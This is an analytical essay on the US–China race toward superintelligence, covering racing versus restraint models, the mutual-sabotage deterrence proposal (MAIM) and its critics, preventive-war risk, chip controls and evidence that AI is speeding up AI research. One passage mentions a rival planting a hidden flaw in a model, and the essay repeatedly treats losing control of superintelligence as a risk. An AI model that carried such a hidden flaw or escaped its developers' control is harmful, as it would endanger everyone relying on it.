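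Katzke and Futerman mostly avoid this problem by assuming that governments are well informed. But a government can understand how powerful superintelligence would be and still trust its engineers to control it. The confident government could be the United States as well as China, since Trump has called the concern about AI's dangers a hoax.

Two governments that worry about losing control of AI might also race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it thinks those two outcomes are equally bad, it will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could lower that 20% chance. The United States goes ahead only because it expects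 that China might, so it would stop if it became confident enough that China would not.

The example also treats Chinese dominance as no better than losing control of AI, which could mean extinction. By contrast, when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If the United States considered losing control more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, and was sure that China could control its own AI, it would do better to stop even in this example. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would reason the other way, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", and accept a risk of 10% or more.

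Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, because its own choice affects what the rival does. A state that holds back can still try to change its rival's mind through talks, sanctions or deterrence. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain. Their argument is good while the rival is undecided, but much weaker once the rival has committed itself to racing.

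They also leave open whether holding back could be right even against a rival committed to racing. In the LessWrong model, holding back against such a rival is never right as long as losing to it is bad, because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In reality, a second racer might add danger by leaving both states less time for safety. If it raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 30%, a state would score −270 on average by joining the race, slightly worse than −260 by staying out. Abraham and colleagues say that their model also leaves out this possibility.

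Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China each to hold back on condition that the other does. Neither they nor other critics of racing are asking the United States to stop alone and hand China the lead. Katzke and Futerman add that the United States can stay ahead in technology generally without a project aimed at superintelligence. That claim was easier to defend in 2024, because leading labs now use their general-purpose models for a growing share of AI research. This makes it harder to separate an ordinary lead in AI from an attempt at superintelligence.

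Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state should do safety research by itself and share what it learns, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. This would help even if the rival kept racing. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But if better methods cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again, and each side would be tempted to race alone. The race would still be much less dangerous, with each side losing 45 on average instead of 180.

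## The case for deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A state has little reason to hold back if it expects its rival to race regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could reduce what either gains from racing by threatening sabotage. If each state could wreck the other's attempt at superintelligence, and both knew it, neither would gain much by trying, even if they didn't trust each other. The scheme is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

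### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence project is a threat whether or not the rival can control the result. If it can, it can dominate everyone else, and if it can't, everyone is in danger. A government therefore has reason to want the project stopped even if it doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

They expect sabotage to follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. At the bottom, a state's agents secretly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI.

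The paper both predicts that states will behave like this and recommends that they keep it possible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), criticize it for blurring the prediction with the recommendation. For example, China might well sabotage an American project, but the United States might still do better to defend the project than to give in. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM replied that AI projects happen to be easy to watch and damage now, and that states should keep them that way as the technology changes.

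Preserving this deterrence would take some unusual policies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want states to tell each other which projects they would attack, escalate in steps, open their data centers to checks, and avoid protecting their AI so heavily that it alarms a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), suggests that supporters of MAIM might put data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

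A government would thus leave its most valuable technology open to attack by its main rival. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, which requires good security. A lab could in principle keep terrorists out and still be vulnerable to a superpower, but few governments would aim for that.

### Could a rival see the forbidden act?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Satellites and radar detect the missiles and show where they came from. A large data center is also easy to see, but the capabilities of the models inside it are not. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software. A model can also become much more capable after training, when its developers give it better tools. A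 foreign government has to judge this from a distance, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) argues that doing so is harder than the original MAIM proposal acknowledges.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies exist to spy on rivals' technology. The leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. A rival could therefore find the projects, but it might not be able to tell how advanced they are. For example, a Chinese analyst who relied on released models would underestimate the American labs.

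Inspections would help a state tell when its rival has crossed the line, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give the state the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat works only if the state can already tell when the line has been crossed. The state could instead threaten something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

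### Where is the red line?

In nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is a single event. Hendrycks has proposed an equivalent for AI, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. This process is expected to drive an intelligence explosion. But AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state could reach the point its rival had vowed to prevent by taking many small steps, none of which would justify a war. It would be hard to name a day on which the automation already under way at the leading labs became a bid for dominance.

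Abecassis also thinks that drawing the line at full automation would be too late, because the next step might be a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. But an earlier line would cover ordinary products, because a company that builds a better programming assistant also builds a system that is better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to.

Defenders reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney cites Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

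In both examples, though, the intruder knows that it is doing something hostile. A company training a better model may not know this, and its government may not either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication failed, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. Elsewhere they dismiss the objection that cyberattacks are hard to trace, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. These two replies are hard to reconcile. An anonymous attack may discourage a project, but it is a poor warning, because the victim has to know who attacked and why before it can do what the attacker wants.

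Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Inspectors could check for these activities more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if full automation proves too close to superintelligence.

### Would sabotage work?

A few surviving nuclear warheads are enough to do unbearable damage, but sabotage has to stop a project whose owner can start again. Abecassis notes that developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good copy of the model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. Data centers with different equipment and different operators would be harder to disable all at once. In the exercises Abecassis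 has seen, players acting as the two governments often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both sides down but never stopped either. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, and the players were also guessing.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr returns to a critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

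Delaney is more hopeful about sabotage. Computing power is concentrated in a few places, and protecting it would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI. China might also plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or only claim to have done so, and the United States might be afraid to use the model in a war. If the American lead is a matter of months, sabotage may only have to delay a project by six months to erase it.

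Even if sabotage can delay a project, the threat of it may not deter a state from starting one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. In the game with a 5% chance of losing control, a state that races alone scores 50 on average and one that holds back scores 0. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the racer, and both states then score 0, racing alone still scores 10 on average, so the state should race. Sabotage would deter it only if each successful act lowered its score by more than 12.5 points on top of the lost project, through wasted money, wrecked buildings or the danger of war.

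Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. If sabotage only delays a project, deterrence has to rest on threats of wider punishment, which are more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose slower and less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a racing state, but it does little to show that threatening sabotage would prevent a confrontation.

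Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that large AI projects might become very hard to penetrate, partly because AI would help guard them. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would it come in time?

A country with missile submarines doesn't need to act on a suspicion, because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. But sabotage has to come before the rival finishes building superintelligence, because a state that already has it may be able to block the sabotage.

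Abecassis worries that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to detect and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to respond. Delaney argues that MAIM depends on progress being neither too fast nor too slow. If it is too fast, China is caught by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States never gets a decisive lead for China to stop.

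A government that did not know which of these it was facing would be tempted to act early. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backward. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to do so.

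Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They argue that the fear motivating sabotage comes from the AI race and would exist without MAIM, but states would then have no agreed steps or warnings to keep a first act of sabotage from escalating. Their hopes for MAIM are also more modest than those for nuclear deterrence, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement with proper checks.

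MAIM probably did not create the danger. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response.

### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

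Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

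Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they show where the argument could fail.

The first step is uncertain because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies gave their government an accurate picture of American research, the government might not see what the research would lead to. The second step could fail because China fears retaliation, or expects to copy American models and stay close behind. Delaney doubts that a government would readily attack civilian data centers on American soil, even though cyberattacks between rivals are routine.

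The third depends on American politics. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and a settlement that left both countries secure would give the United States most of what it wants. China might also offer to limit its own AI in return. But a president who gave in could look weak, and the United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

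Delaney's figures also imply, though he does not say so, that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working as its supporters hope and a 17% chance of leading to an open contest between nuclear powers. He estimates that China attacks successfully in 42% of cases and that the United States backs down in 60% of those. In the rest, the United States presses on after the attack. That contest need not become a war, but it would not be a success for deterrence.

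Delaney leaves open the separate question of whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks researchers cannot solve alignment without a long pause might accept considerable sabotage to get one, but someone who thinks alignment is manageable, or who fears nuclear war above all, would not. The first person would also want data centers built so that they are exposed to attack, while the second would want them protected.

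### Would fear of a rival's lead cause war?

States have often gone to war because they expected to be weaker later. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why a peaceful deal may not prevent this. War is destructive, so both sides would usually prefer some way of dividing what they want to fighting over it. But if one side is growing stronger, it can break the deal later, and the other side has little reason to trust a promise not to.

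Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each expects 40 from fighting, which is a 50% chance of winning 100, minus the 10 lost, so both prefer an even split. Now suppose one of them will soon be 95% certain to win any war. It will then expect 85 from fighting and accept no less in a deal, which leaves the other with 15 at most. The other state expects 40 if it fights today, so it attacks, although both would do better if the rising state could bind itself to the even split.

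The United States would find it very hard to bind itself, and the settlement Aschenbrenner proposed has the same weakness. Delaney raises the idea of building a rule into American AI systems that they must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to make an AI without that rule. China would have to believe that the rule existed and worked, and the United States might not want to accept such a strict limit.

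With nuclear weapons, a war might take 60 points from each side instead of 10. Fighting today would then score −10 for the weaker state, which is worse than a settlement that left it with nothing. So a nuclear-armed government should attack only if it regards domination as far worse than getting nothing. Some leaders might see it that way, especially if they expected domination to end their own power, and perhaps their lives.

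The historical cases are mixed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's nuclear program, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Iran's nuclear program, by contrast, was attacked. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have been behind the Stuxnet cyberattack, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither China in 1964 nor Iran in 2025 had a nuclear weapon, so these cases are weak evidence about attacking a country that does. Rendall and colleagues think the Cuban missile crisis is a better guide. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war with the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba, although it chose a blockade rather than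 an air strike.

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic study of what would push a state toward a preventive attack over AGI. A summary in the newsletter Import AI lists four factors: the kind of power shift the state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last.

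Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely overall. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the usual account of MAIM, the state that is behind attacks the leader, but this finding suggests that the leader may be the more likely attacker. That makes some sense, because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better weapons to attack with.

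American experts have started to discuss attacks on Chinese AI projects in public. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* described a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes suggested sabotage and cyberattacks, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Data centers are already targets in war, as Iran hit Amazon's in the Gulf earlier that year during its conflict with the United States.

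Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because China can hope to catch up and Russia has little AI industry of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in Russia's position might prefer war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them.

The RAND findings also create a problem for people who warn about superintelligence. MAIM works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters might try to make China more worried about an American race. But the same belief makes a preventive attack more likely. According to *Import AI*, this is a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, and it isn't settled by the answer most people would give, that officials should know the truth.

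To reduce the fear itself, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He also proposes that the United States learn as much as it can about Chinese progress, keep up in AI, and protect its data centers and infrastructure so well that no attack could be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, rather than on winning or slowing the race. Relying on resilience is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

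The choice between them depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so one state would never be able to overpower the rest. In that case, a well-protected American data center would threaten nobody. If the jump were sudden, China would fear the same data center because it could no longer stop the project inside. Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that neither government seemed to expect a sudden jump. Trump wrote in September that whoever wins AI wins, so the American view may be changing, though one side could also win a gradual contest.

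### Taiwan

A war over AI might start in Taiwan, because the United States and China both want the chips its factories make. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would defend the island. Rendall and colleagues expect that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

China could also sabotage American AI without attacking American territory, by blockading Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China would have less to lose from a blockade than it once did, because American export controls already deny it many of the best chips. But the chips already in American data centers would keep running, so a blockade would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that was only months away. China would therefore have to act well before it could be sure that it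 needed to.

A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on data centers. Delaney notes that if the United States and China were already fighting over the island, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem much less outlandish than they do in peacetime. China might then attack American data centers even if it had never been willing to start a war over AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build their own supply of AI chips, so that a conflict over Taiwan would not cripple them. But new chip factories take years to build, and each one that opened would make a blockade of Taiwan less harmful to the United States. If China were considering a blockade to hold back American AI, it would have a reason to act before the factories were finished.

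## The case that no national lead will be decisive, and how large a lead could grow

Racing, restraint and deterrence by sabotage are all responses to the prospect of one state pulling far ahead in AI. Sceptics doubt this will happen. They expect ideas to leak and rivals to copy them within months, while new weapons take years to test and build, and armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If they are right, states have much less reason to race or to sabotage each other.

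### Why leads tend to fade

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He thought AI had more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any particular weapon. Companies develop much of it for civilian customers, so military uses might spread quickly and give the first country to adopt them only a brief advantage. He also said military AI might be hard to build from commercial products, in which case an early lead would last longer.

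Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a technology with many uses makes a country powerful only once it has spread through the economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it was better at spreading machine production across industries. By the same reasoning, a country whose factories and hospitals use good AI well may gain more than the country with the best model. But Ding's historical cases depend on a shortage of skilled people, and AI that could do an engineer's job would ease that shortage.

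The defense analyst Paul Scharre makes the military argument in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), which begins with the war between the United States and Iran from February 28 to April 8. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its government and its control of the Strait of Hormuz. American planners had used AI to rank targets and put together strikes, which Scharre calls probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. But AI did not solve the problem of cost. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million, while the Iranian drone it shoots down costs at most $35,000, and the United States used up about half of its Patriots.

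Scharre expects China's military to have equally good models within months, so the advantage will go to whichever military first learns to use them well. The US military has been slow to adopt cheap drones, even though they require no secret technology. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. A Pentagon program that began in 2023 was supposed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, but it produced hundreds. Britain was the first country to innovate with aircraft carriers, but it gave control of naval aviation to its air force and had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War.

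Distrust can delay adoption too. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first and then too little, even after it has become reliable. He is discussing AI built for particular tasks, not AGI.

The Iran war is good evidence that better AI for choosing targets does not win a war by itself. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the United States was using the models of early 2026 and had not gained decades of extra weapons research from them. Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre takes this to mean that methods usually matter more than equipment. But a state that is 20 years behind will often give in before a war starts, so a study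 of actual wars cannot show how much a very large gap matters. The gap was large in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example, but Biddle has argued that even there American technology was so destructive partly because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly.

A state with a better weapon design would still have to test and manufacture the weapon. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ferguson expects AI to reorder military power profoundly, but thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defense industries. An AI system might design a thousand interceptors in a day, but engineers would still have to test some of them against real targets, and factories would have to make the rocket motors. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it might turn a slightly worse design into a much larger arsenal.

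### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949. This is the closest historical test of a decisive lead, and much of it went as a sceptic would predict. Production was slow, and the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union still defied it, blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and other spies passed designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States also overestimated how long its lead would last.

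The comparison is limited, partly because the United States never tried to dominate the world. AI can also help researchers build better AI, whereas owning a bomb did not help scientists invent the next weapon faster. And the Soviet Union could protect itself with far fewer bombs than the United States had, because a few were enough to destroy cities. A second-best AI system might not protect its owner in this way, although a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would still have its missiles.

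### How months could become years

The opposing case starts from the idea that a short lead in time could become a large lead in technology. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, which amounts to six months of progress when AI research runs at its normal speed. Now suppose the leader automates its research, which then runs ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made 60 months of progress at the old speed. Even if the follower then speeds up just as much, its six-month delay still leaves it five years behind in technology, measured at the old speed.

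How large the gap becomes depends on what the follower can copy and on how much of the work AI can speed up.

| Situation | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at normal speed |
|---|---|
| Research runs at normal speed | 6 |
| Research runs ten times as fast, and the follower copies nothing | 60 |
| Research runs ten times as fast, and the follower copies every advance after two months | 20 |
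| Research runs ten times as fast, but half of a project is building and testing, which do not speed up | 11 |

The last row applies to something like a new missile. If it normally takes five years to research and five to build and test, faster research cuts the total from ten years to five and a half. Weapons progress is then only 1.8 times as fast, so a six-month lead is worth about 11 months of progress at the old pace. The sceptics can therefore accept a very fast explosion in AI software and still expect a modest military lead, at least until AI also speeds up factories and testing. Cyberweapons are a likely exception because they need hardly any building.

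In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the research organization Forethought, consider it plausible that research could speed up three to six times. They estimate that better software has recently doubled what developers can get out of the same chips about every six months. At that pace, a six-month lead amounts to one doubling. If research were three to six times as fast, the same lead would amount to three to six doublings, or an advantage of 8 to 64 times. At ten times the speed, a number chosen for convenience, the advantage would be about 1,000 times, if researchers did not run out of improvements to find.

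Copying might also become harder during an explosion. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post on LessWrong, argued that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The leader's AI could also defend it against hackers. This is plausible if AI does all the work and the leader can trust it. Until then, the people running the project can still leak its secrets, and someone could still steal the finished model's files.

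### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone, by becoming much richer than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this might happen. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that is twice as large stays twice as large. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, and so on. Growth could then keep accelerating, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

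In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is always proportional to its size. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches size Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year, and another starts at size 2 with a growth rate of 2%. The larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller after 40 years, and about 50 times after 49 years. The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can only describe part of the path, but it shows how a modest lead could grow enormous.

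Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

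However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to make the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips. Forethought supposes that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, but a government that expected its economy to double every year might accept that. Allies might be more reluctant, because if half the world could outgrow the other half, a group within the winning half could later outgrow its partners.

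Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to a decisive national lead is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. American companies would also have strong reasons to spread their advances, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn more by, for example, showing German workers how to build robots in a German factory. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

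Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an alliance of democracies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try this. Forethought leaves aside whether the countries falling behind would go to war to prevent it.

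A country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more resources than everyone else. But a country that began with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources. In that case, expanding into space would make an existing leader's position permanent, but it wouldn't make any country dominant that wasn't already.

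Sytsma's model makes some of these arguments more precise. It simulates a leading and a lagging bloc over 20 years, with an initial lead that lasts 3 to 24 months. Each bloc's income depends on how good its AI is, how widely it uses AI and how many chips it has. A richer bloc can buy more chips, which let it use more AI, and its AI improves with use. But copying shrinks the gap between the blocs. Because nobody knows how strong these effects would be, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values.

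In about a fifth of the runs, the two blocs moved back toward equality, however long the initial lead had lasted. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which values Sytsma chose to try. The most important value is the rate at which a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself, which Sytsma drew evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year. At 0.5, the lead grows by about 65% a year. Because most of that range is above zero, more than 60% of the runs assumed that a lead grows by itself. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs ended with one.

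Even the upper limit of 0.5 depends on a guess about how much rivals copy. Sytsma got it by assuming that AI makes software research four times as fast, that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals have copied its advances. If the leader kept half, the limit would double.

The model is more informative about when a follower should act. Sytsma tested a follower that begins a campaign against the leader's chips and research once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest campaign prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Critics of MAIM worry that states will be tempted to act early, and this result strengthens that temptation.

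### The American lead in late 2026

When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). DeepSeek has reason to flatter its own product, but independent estimates have been similar. The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and in October 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

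Both figures leave out unreleased models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic alone finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If the strongest American models increasingly stay inside the labs, the gap that matters for an intelligence explosion could grow while the gap between public models stays the same.

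The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Huawei's output this year is expected to be 4% of Nvidia's. That figure excludes chips that China smuggles in or rents abroad, but it suggests a very large gap. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the computing power, that country can run roughly ten times as many AI researchers or intelligence analysts. Scharre compares computing power to factory capacity in the industrial age, which is why he supports chip controls even though he expects China to match American models.

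American policy on selling chips to China has been inconsistent. Washington steadily tightened its controls under the first Trump administration and under President Joe Biden. It also pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the machines that make the most advanced chips, though China has made progress with an older generation of machines. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but none had reached China by April. Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China.

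A rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16 restricts this rental trade. It requires a license for advanced chips meant for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to rented chips. If that is right, rented chips have been an important reason for China's short lag, and the gap could grow in 2027. But the department may still grant licenses, and companies may find ways around the rule.

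Chip controls do little to stop distillation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all caught foreign competitors attempting on a large scale. Scharre thinks distillation cancels out the American advantage in the most advanced models. He wants the companies to share information about it without breaking antitrust law, and the US government to sanction the Chinese firms responsible. He hopes such measures could extend a three-month lead to 18 months, which would give armed forces and cybersecurity experts more time but would not give the United States a lasting advantage.

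Distillation works only if the copier can query the stronger model. A lab can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, and a rival would then have to steal the model or work out the methods behind it. Secrecy has already slowed copying a little. Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that were good at hacking, and in April Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated that others would be able to download equally capable models in 12 to 18 months.

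Theft would be more serious, because a stolen model gives the thief years of work at once. Transformer judged Anthropic's security inadequate in April, after a leak involving Mythos, one of the restricted models. But China would need enough chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, and the model would soon be out of date during an intelligence explosion.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

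The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and reported on November 5 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It was much less sure how much of the speed-up came from AI, but estimated perhaps 80%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

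At 1.9 times the old speed, a six-month lead is worth a little over 11 months of progress, which is a noticeable change but far less than the five years in the example. The figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's own reservations: the figure relies on tests with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The speed-up could also grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the published report, and that METR's own staff disagreed about some of it.

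OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

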